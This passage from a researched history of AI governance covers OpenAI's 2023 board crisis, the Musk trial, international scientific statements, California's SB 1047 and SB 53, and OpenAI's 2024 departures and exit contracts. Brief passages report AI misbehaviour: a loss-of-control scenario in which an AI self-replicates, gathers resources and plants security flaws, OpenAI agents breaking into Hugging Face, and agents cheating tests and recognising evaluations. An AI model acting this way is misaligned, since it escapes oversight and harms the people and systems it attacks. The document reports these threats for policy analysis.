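In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how companies and governments can make their promises about AI credible. It compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot while OpenAI released ChatGPT. Altman told Toner that the paper had harmed OpenAI, then tried to remove her from the board. The New York Times reported that he told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

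The quarrel over Toner's paper probably did not cause the dismissal. Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported removing Toner. Toner has said that by late October the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman.

But the quarrel probably explains some of the haste. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the board would have been split three to three and his critics would have lost their majority. If he did misreport McCauley's opinion, he also gave the directors a new example of the behaviour they were discussing.

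### The breakdown of trust

Toner gave her fullest public explanation on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, and had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that two executives had come to the board with accounts of manipulation and "psychological abuse", supported by screenshots.

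The charge about ChatGPT is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI released the product as a research preview and few people there expected it to become famous. The charge about safety processes is more serious. Outside directors see very little of a company for themselves, so a board that could not rely on Altman's description of a safety process could not tell whether the process worked. McCauley testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but The Mendocino Voice (2026), reporting her evidence, notes that this structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman over his honesty, without objecting to any particular model, and still be acting partly out of concern for safety.

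In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the old board had acted within its powers but hurriedly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

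OpenAI treated the findings as a vindication and gave Altman back his seat on the board, but they were less favourable to him than that. Few kinds of conduct oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, and a board may still have good reason to dismiss one for conduct that does not. WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's reasons. This means the directors believed Altman had not been candid, but not necessarily that they were right. OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with that question. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and both Altman and Brockman.

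### Sutskever's memo

Much more evidence came out through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit.

His lawyers obtained a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for the three outside directors in the autumn of 2023. On its first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. The directors had asked Sutskever for evidence, probably at D'Angelo's suggestion. He sent the memo as a disappearing message and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. Sutskever believed the right response was to dismiss Altman.

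The deposition confirms that the complaint was mainly about honesty and management, and shows how little anyone had checked. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard it from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. He did not ask Lightcap about it or speak to several other people the memo described, saying, "It didn't occur to me."

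One section directly concerned safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, another executive, thought the new model GPT-4 Turbo needed review by the Deployment Safety Board before release. This looks like the kind of thing Toner meant by inaccurate information about safety processes. But Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model, or even whether Altman had opposed a review. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

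He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. He had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way, and this may have been the directors' most damaging mistake.

### What the trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Murati had been the source of much of Sutskever's memo, and her recorded testimony, given under oath, filled part of the gap in it. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said that he had sometimes deceived her. Her evidence makes it hard to describe the dismissal as the work of a few outsiders who feared AI, because she ran OpenAI's research and products. She was hardly Altman's committed enemy either, since within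 days of the dismissal she wanted him back.

Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour, with "no one single cause". Daily Journal reports that she repeated under oath her claim that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The phrase "toxic culture of lying" came from a director who had voted for the dismissal, according to Atkins (2026), *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so". He acknowledged having heard people he had done business with call him a liar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

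Sutskever repeated his accusation in court. In his deposition he had spoken only of considering the dismissal for a year, although the headline of Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests a year-long investigation. He told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. This is the clearest connection any director has made between the complaints about honesty and the fear of AI. Sutskever's testimony is more believable because he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares, which gave him a strong financial reason not to damage its chief executive.

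The witnesses agree quite closely, but they are not fully independent, because several had discussed the same screenshots in 2023. As the owner of a rival company, Musk also had reasons to attack Altman. The trial could reveal little about how far fear of extinction had influenced the directors, because the judge ruled that existential risk was outside its scope.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not decide whether Altman had been honest. Musk, who had asked the court to remove Altman from the board, said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. As of late 2026, the verdict still stands.

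### Whether such a board can restrain a company

The directors had all the legal power they needed to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal lasted five days. Employees threatened to leave, and the threat was believable only because Microsoft offered them jobs, computing power and the right to keep using OpenAI's technology.

Toner's remark about the mission was defensible in principle, because a board with a duty to humanity might have to close a company that endangered people. Sutskever told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that this was not such a case. In practice, closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work, because the researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have stopped them. That would have been a worse outcome for anyone worried about loss of control.

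The board might have done better with more preparation. It had not warned Microsoft or lined up a successor who supported the decision, and it never gave the staff its evidence. Some of the 745 employees might not have signed if the board had explained its decision. But the directors' evidence was largely second-hand, and much of it came from an executive who was soon asking for Altman's return. The episode shows that a board needs to keep the support of a good part of the staff or have some way to stop the work from moving elsewhere. It is a single, badly handled case, so it does not prove that no board can restrain an AI company.

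In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the structure that had made the dismissal possible. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a public purpose with shareholders' financial interests, and the cap on profits was removed. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5% by late 2026.

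The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, so in theory it could cause another dismissal. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors may consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model. This improves on 2023 in one respect, because a board that can stop a release does not have to dismiss a popular chief executive to act on its objections.

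On everything else, the company's board now considers shareholders' interests, whereas the old board could put the mission first. The foundation's and company's boards also began with almost the same members, including Altman, so the foundation would mostly be supervising itself. The committee depends on the company for information about its models, as the directors did in 2023. Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is able to judge that information for himself and is alarmed enough to ask for more.

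## What governments were asked to do, and who objected

OpenAI's board could not restrain the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Many worried researchers had wanted governments to step in before either happened. In October 2023, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures for governments and companies. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

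### What 25 researchers agreed on

Twenty-five people wrote the paper, including Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a third Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four of the 25 worked at Chinese universities. They agreed that AI might surpass people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, and that hardly anyone was preparing for it. They gave no probability of catastrophe and acknowledged that researchers did not agree on how extreme risks would arise.

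"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates meant that the effective computing power used to train a leading model was growing about tenfold a year.

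Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, an AI system with a goal its developers never intended wins people's trust, acquires money, forms alliances with people and other AI systems, and copies itself across the world's servers as computer worms do. Because AI already helped write much of the world's software, the system could also plant security flaws and exploit them later.

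In the other scenario, which resembles Hendrycks's account, people hand over control to AI because companies and armies that still paid people to check its decisions would lose to rivals that did not. LeCun's point that machines have no urge to dominate does not apply here, since this could happen even if machines wanted nothing.

The researchers asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They called this comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but gave no calculation to support the figure. They wanted governments to make developers register frontier models, report accidents and give outside auditors full access from the start of development. For exceptionally capable systems, they said governments should be ready to require licences, stop development and demand security strong enough to keep out other states' hackers.

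They also wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot rule them out, because a slightly different test might find one that earlier tests missed. Developers would therefore have to make a safety case, as aircraft manufacturers already do. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system would stay within set limits.

The rules would tighten automatically as AI reached certain abilities and relax if progress slowed. This was a clever way to handle the disagreement about timing. Someone who expects AI to stay weak for decades can accept such rules, because the strict ones would not apply until much later and a safety case for a weak system is easy to write. But somebody still has to decide when AI has reached each threshold, and by 2026 Anthropic often could not tell whether its own models had crossed one.

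### Bletchley and the scientific reports

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the resulting statement, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and named both deliberate misuse and problems of control as risks.

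The declaration did not mention extinction and set no binding rules. The governments agreed to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", to support a network of safety researchers and to meet again. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test models. This was far less than Bengio and his co-authors had asked for a few days earlier, but it was unusual for the United States and China to endorse the same description of the danger.

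The summit also led to an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio. According to Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, the interim edition of May 2024 called the future course of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain", with very good and very bad outcomes both possible even in the near future. The report recorded that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, concluded that countries should take precautions first and urgently agree on which risks were intolerable. A sceptic could conclude from the same uncertainty that it was too early for laws.

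The first full edition, in January 2025, found experts still divided over loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. The second, in February 2026, judged that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, although they were getting better at working alone and at recognising tests. A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

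### The red lines agreed in Beijing

Scientists from China and the West went further than their governments. They met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, and again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and proposed that no AI system should:

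- be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Most of these limits apply to what a system is *able* to do, so a model could cross one without misbehaving. That standard is very strict and would be hard to enforce, because tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. The word "unduly" is also vague. To enforce the limits, the scientists wanted each country to register large training runs. A country's access to world markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit.

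The 24 signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Two of them, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, came from Chinese AI companies. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, noted that neither had expressed major concerns about such risks before, and that signing did not commit their companies to anything.

The newsletter also reported the views of two influential Chinese experts who spoke that month. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua and a co-author of the *Science* paper, thought countries had an obvious common interest in preventing loss of control. He suggested worldwide minimum rules like those for civil aviation, with each country free to govern everyday uses of AI. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, thought AI might cause human extinction. He wanted every future model to be certified as safe and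 at least 10 or 15% of research spending to go to safety, well below the third he had endorsed with the other scientists. He said that makers of nuclear plant equipment spent 95% of their research money on safety.

Both men also supported open-source AI, and Zhang argued that it makes models easier for outsiders to check. In America, supporters of open models usually doubted the danger, as LeCun and Ng did, but Zhang took it seriously.

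On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Two weeks later China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but he announced nothing new. The country's main science fund still offered little money for alignment research. The meetings weaken a common excuse for racing, that nobody in China shares the fear, but they don't show that the Chinese government would slow down.

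In Venice that September, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could eventually set common standards for these checks.

### What California's bill required

Supporting a summit declaration commits people to little. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, proposed legally binding rules for the companies, and people had to say whether they would accept them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported.

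California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that computation. The bill also covered a company that adapted a covered model if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on further training. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

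The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following when a model caused it or materially helped somebody to cause it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be guilty of a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
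- other harm of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The third item came closest to covering loss of control. A program can't legally have criminal intent, so the drafters defined the harm by the crime a human would have committed by doing the same thing.

The bill would have required developers to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol before training it. Developers would then have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, a protection several people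 leaving OpenAI had asked for.

A developer that broke the law and caused harm or imminent danger could have to pay up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million model, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages. In deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, the court could compare the company's protocol with those of its competitors, which would have given some legal force to the safety frameworks that companies had written for themselves.

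### Supporters

In August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum". The bill required no licence or official permission to train or release a model, and companies would assess their own risks. The four professors were therefore supporting much less than three of them had demanded in *Science*.

Critics said the bill was based on science fiction. Supporters replied that if the dangers were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. That does not follow, because a company would have to pay auditors and lawyers whether or not the dangers were real. But this cost would have been small next to the $100 million or more it cost to train a covered model.

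In the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, researchers who disagreed about the risks and about the bill itself all urged the governor to sign it. On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also backed the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they thought the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks.

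Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories to the letter, including Jan Leike and the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, and reported that 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, so the letter is weak evidence of what most employees thought. But those 37 publicly contradicted their employers, which is a good reason to think they were sincere.

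### Opponents

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection helped start the boom in neural networks, published the best-known academic criticism of the bill. In a Fortune commentary, Li (2024) argued that no developer could foresee every use of a model, and that the shutdown rule would "devastate" open-source work because programmers would fear losing the models they built on. Universities depend on such models for research and teaching. She also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes.

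The final text partly addressed her objection. It required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. But developers still had to take reasonable care that those copies did not cause critical harm, even though they could not recall them. Meta, which gave its models away, might have decided that the legal risk was too great to continue. This is the more convincing form of LeCun's warning, quoted by The Nation (2024), that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die". Most start-ups would never have trained a model covered by the bill, but many relied on free models from Meta, which would have. ThePrint reported that Meta told Wiener the bill would make California unfavourable for developing AI.

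Andrew Ng objected to any regulation of the technology itself. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use it to build a bomb, so in his view lawmakers should regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor.

But the bill asked for reasonable care, not a guarantee. The comparison also works only when someone other than the developer chooses what the technology does. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing, so regulators had no product to inspect, and OpenAI was the only company that could have prevented the attack by taking more care with the agents. Ng had a stronger argument when he said that open models help outside researchers find safety problems.

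OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener on 21 August that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security, and so called for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws (OpenAI, 2024). He also warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and companies out of California. The bill's supporters had already replied that it covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based.

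Kwon was right that the expertise was mostly in Washington. But the three federal bills he named as having OpenAI's support would have backed a federal testing institute, research computing and education without imposing safety duties on developers. The year before, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could revoke licences. A company that wanted strict federal rules could have accepted a milder state law while it waited for Congress to pass them.

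### Anthropic's qualified support

Anthropic had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Lawmakers adopted many of its suggestions, dropping a proposed regulator and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, particularly welcomed the requirement that companies publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, because at the time nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

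Amodei preferred to make companies pay for disasters rather than prescribe precautions, since nobody yet knew which precautions were best. Liability is a reasonable way to discourage a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, but it does far less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Even after a smaller catastrophe, a company cannot pay more than it has. He thought stricter rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and in June 2026 he asked for compulsory tests of frontier models.

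### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he was willing to consider a law for California alone. But he objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could become just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

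The first complaint suggests that the law should cover more models, but the second suggests that it should require less of those it did cover. Most of the bill's opponents would have objected even more to a wider law.

The figures in the *Science* paper nevertheless support him on cost. If chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient, the cost of training a model with given abilities falls by a factor of 3.5 a year. Matching a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would then cost about $8 million two years later, and the bill would not have covered the cheaper model. The best arguments for the threshold are that new dangers should appear first in the most expensive models, and that a developer knows a model's size before training it but can test its abilities only afterwards.

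### The laws that followed

Newsom also recruited experts to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li helped lead the work. Wiener used their report for a new bill, SB 53. A coalition led by the youth organisation Encode (2025) urged Newsom to sign it. The bill became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

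| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety rules | Required | Required of large developers |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Time allowed for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

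The new law depends mainly on disclosure. At one stage lawmakers wanted companies at least to reveal whether they could shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Later amendments let developers with revenue below $500 million publish a less demanding report, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, according to another Assembly analysis. Near misses, often the most useful warnings, may therefore go unreported. The new law is more direct than the old bill in one respect, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

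New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks but restores the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is very little for a company that meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

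The sponsors of these laws soon said that more was needed. On 3 September 2026, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. Wiener was among the five signatories. They cited agents that cheated in tests and hacked real companies, and asked the laboratories to negotiate a common limit on the speed of development, verified by outsiders. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The pause letter had called for a similar agreement, but with a government moratorium if the laboratories failed to reach one. Amodei separately called for a slower pace nine days after the sponsors' statement.

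By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, a power that SB 1047 did not give to any agency. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's bill would set no binding safety standards. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, which is close to what the 25 researchers had asked for in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have separately proposed to outlaw superintelligence.

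None of these proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, and OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's research by about then.

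## Departures from OpenAI in 2024 and the right to speak

People at OpenAI had a particular reason to want the whistleblower protections in California's bill. At least eleven employees who worked on safety, or on preparing for AGI, left the company in 2024. Under its exit contracts until late May of that year, employees who left risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

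Five of the eleven gave OpenAI's attitude to safety or to its mission as a reason for leaving:

| Left in 2024 | Who | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | None at first; in September, that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself | Signed an open letter and testified to the Senate |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project |
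| 16 May | Jan Leike, co-head of Superalignment | Disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, including safety | Joined Anthropic |
| November | Richard Ngo, governance researcher | Found it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world; had other reasons too | Planned mostly independent research |
| Late November | Rosie Campbell, policy researcher | Had lost her team and many colleagues, and thought she could serve the mission better outside | Joined Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might matter morally |

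The other six gave different reasons or none:

| Left in 2024 | Who | Reason given | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher | OpenAI dismissed him, alleging a leak | Started an investment fund |
| May | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-head of Superalignment | A new project that meant a lot to him | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
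| August | John Schulman, co-founder | Wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab |
| October | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Planned policy work at a non-profit |
| November | Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety | Wanted a change after almost seven years | Joined Thinking Machines Lab |
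| November | Steven Adler, safety researcher | None, though he said in January 2025 that the pace of AI frightened him | Wrote about AI independently |

Some of these people are hard to classify. Ngo told colleagues that he had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the previous twelve months, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. But in the same message, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he said there was "no single main driver" of his decision to leave.

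In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety and did not accuse the company of neglecting it. But he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. He treated whether the labs were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, and left it open. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable, but said OpenAI's had become too much for him. He also thought working there biased him and made outsiders doubt what he said.

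OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner together with Pavel Izmailov, one of the lead researchers on the weak-to-strong experiments. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a harmless planning document about safety with outside researchers, and that he had earlier angered managers by warning the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of the warning.

### The week of 14 May

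Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, the day after OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. He had mostly stayed away from the company since the attempt to remove Altman. In his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Yet his memo to the board the previous autumn had accused Altman of habitual lying. He may have changed his mind, but he held billions of dollars in the company's shares, so his friendly farewell is poor evidence of what he thought.

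Leike first announced only "I resigned," then explained why in a series of posts on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for alignment research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for a long time and had reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes struggled to get computing power, although the company had promised it 20%. His best-known line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

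His complaint went well beyond his own team. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society as well as alignment. He did not name Altman or claim that any existing model was about to cause a disaster.

On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI told Wired that other research groups would absorb the team's work (Quartz), and a source told CNBC that some members were moving to several different teams (NBC Los Angeles). Schulman took over research on long-term risks while still running the team that fine-tuned models after their main training (Computing, *OpenAI prioritising 'shiny products' over safety, says departing researcher*).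 He left for Anthropic less than three months later.

Schulman told his colleagues that a lack of support was not why he was leaving, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. This contradicts Leike's account. Schulman's other team worked on products, so he may have found it easier to get what he needed. He was also writing a farewell to a company he had helped found, whereas Leike had little to gain by criticizing his former employer.

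Altman replied to Leike within hours that "he's right we have a lot more to do", and promised a longer answer. He and Brockman published it on Saturday, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes it as a response to Leike's criticism. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and laid the foundations for releasing models safely, and that its safety work would have to improve as the models did. They did not know when future systems would be safe enough to release, and said it was fine if this caused delays.

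The willingness to delay was the most concrete part of their reply, but they set no standard for judging whether they had kept to it. They didn't say why they had closed the team or whether it had received the computing power they had promised. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, found no new information in the reply. His long blog post about the departures, *OpenAI*, also quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who was not worried about existential risk but thought that Altman owed people an answer. Lee wanted to know whether Altman had stopped believing in the danger, or still believed in it but thought the team had the wrong approach or poor managers.

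Other people took the vagueness as a sign that nothing much was wrong. One commentator argued that nobody who thought their employer was about to destroy humanity would merely resign and post hints. That is a fair objection to rumours of a dangerous secret invention, but Leike was complaining about OpenAI's direction. Arthur Breitman, a technologist whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggested a more ordinary explanation, that priorities had changed and the safety teams were no longer getting staff or chips. Former insiders later told Fortune about refused requests for chips, which supports his explanation.

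### How the exit contracts worked

Leike could easily have lost a great deal of money by speaking out. On the day Leike published his criticism, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company ever, even on the basis of public information. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

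Many employees received more of their pay in a form of equity called profit participation units than in salary. Equity vests when an employee has worked long enough to have earned it, and employees generally assume that the company can't then take it back. OpenAI's contracts made that assumption unsafe:

1. New employees accepted terms under which a leaver had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. A general release usually means only a promise not to sue over past events, so few people worried about it.
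2. When they resigned, OpenAI sent them a release that also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. In at least two cases it gave them seven days to sign, and it resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer.
3. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units. It told him instead that he could not take part in future sales of them.

The last threat, exclusion from share sales, was almost as serious as the first. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Someone excluded from every sale would still own units worth millions of dollars on paper but could not sell them. The company's documents also let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero.

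Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he would lose units that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Most people signed. Saunders had announced his resignation on LessWrong without giving a reason, and he answered "no comment" when somebody asked for one.

OpenAI said after the first article that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. On 18 May, Altman apologised for the clause that allowed the company to do so, writing, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

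Four days later Vox published leaked documents that made this harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days or lose their units. In April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held the equity, and all three signatures on the page were his. Those papers contained several clauses for taking the equity back. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know.

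The signatures prove that he approved the terms, but not quite that he knew what they said, since busy executives do sign papers they haven't read. However, OpenAI's representatives relied on the clause in emails to departing employees that spring, and changed tactics when someone challenged it, so it was not an isolated mistake. OpenAI's claim that it had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but it had no need to take equity from people whom the threat had frightened into signing.

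Todor Markov, a researcher who left for Anthropic, later accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Markov's court declaration, in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity". Markov worked for a competitor by then, but much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, and he expected to lose money if Musk won.

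On 22 and 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units whether or not their owner had signed, which would cover Kokotajlo. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most former employees from the agreements they had signed, except where OpenAI had promised not to criticise the employee either.

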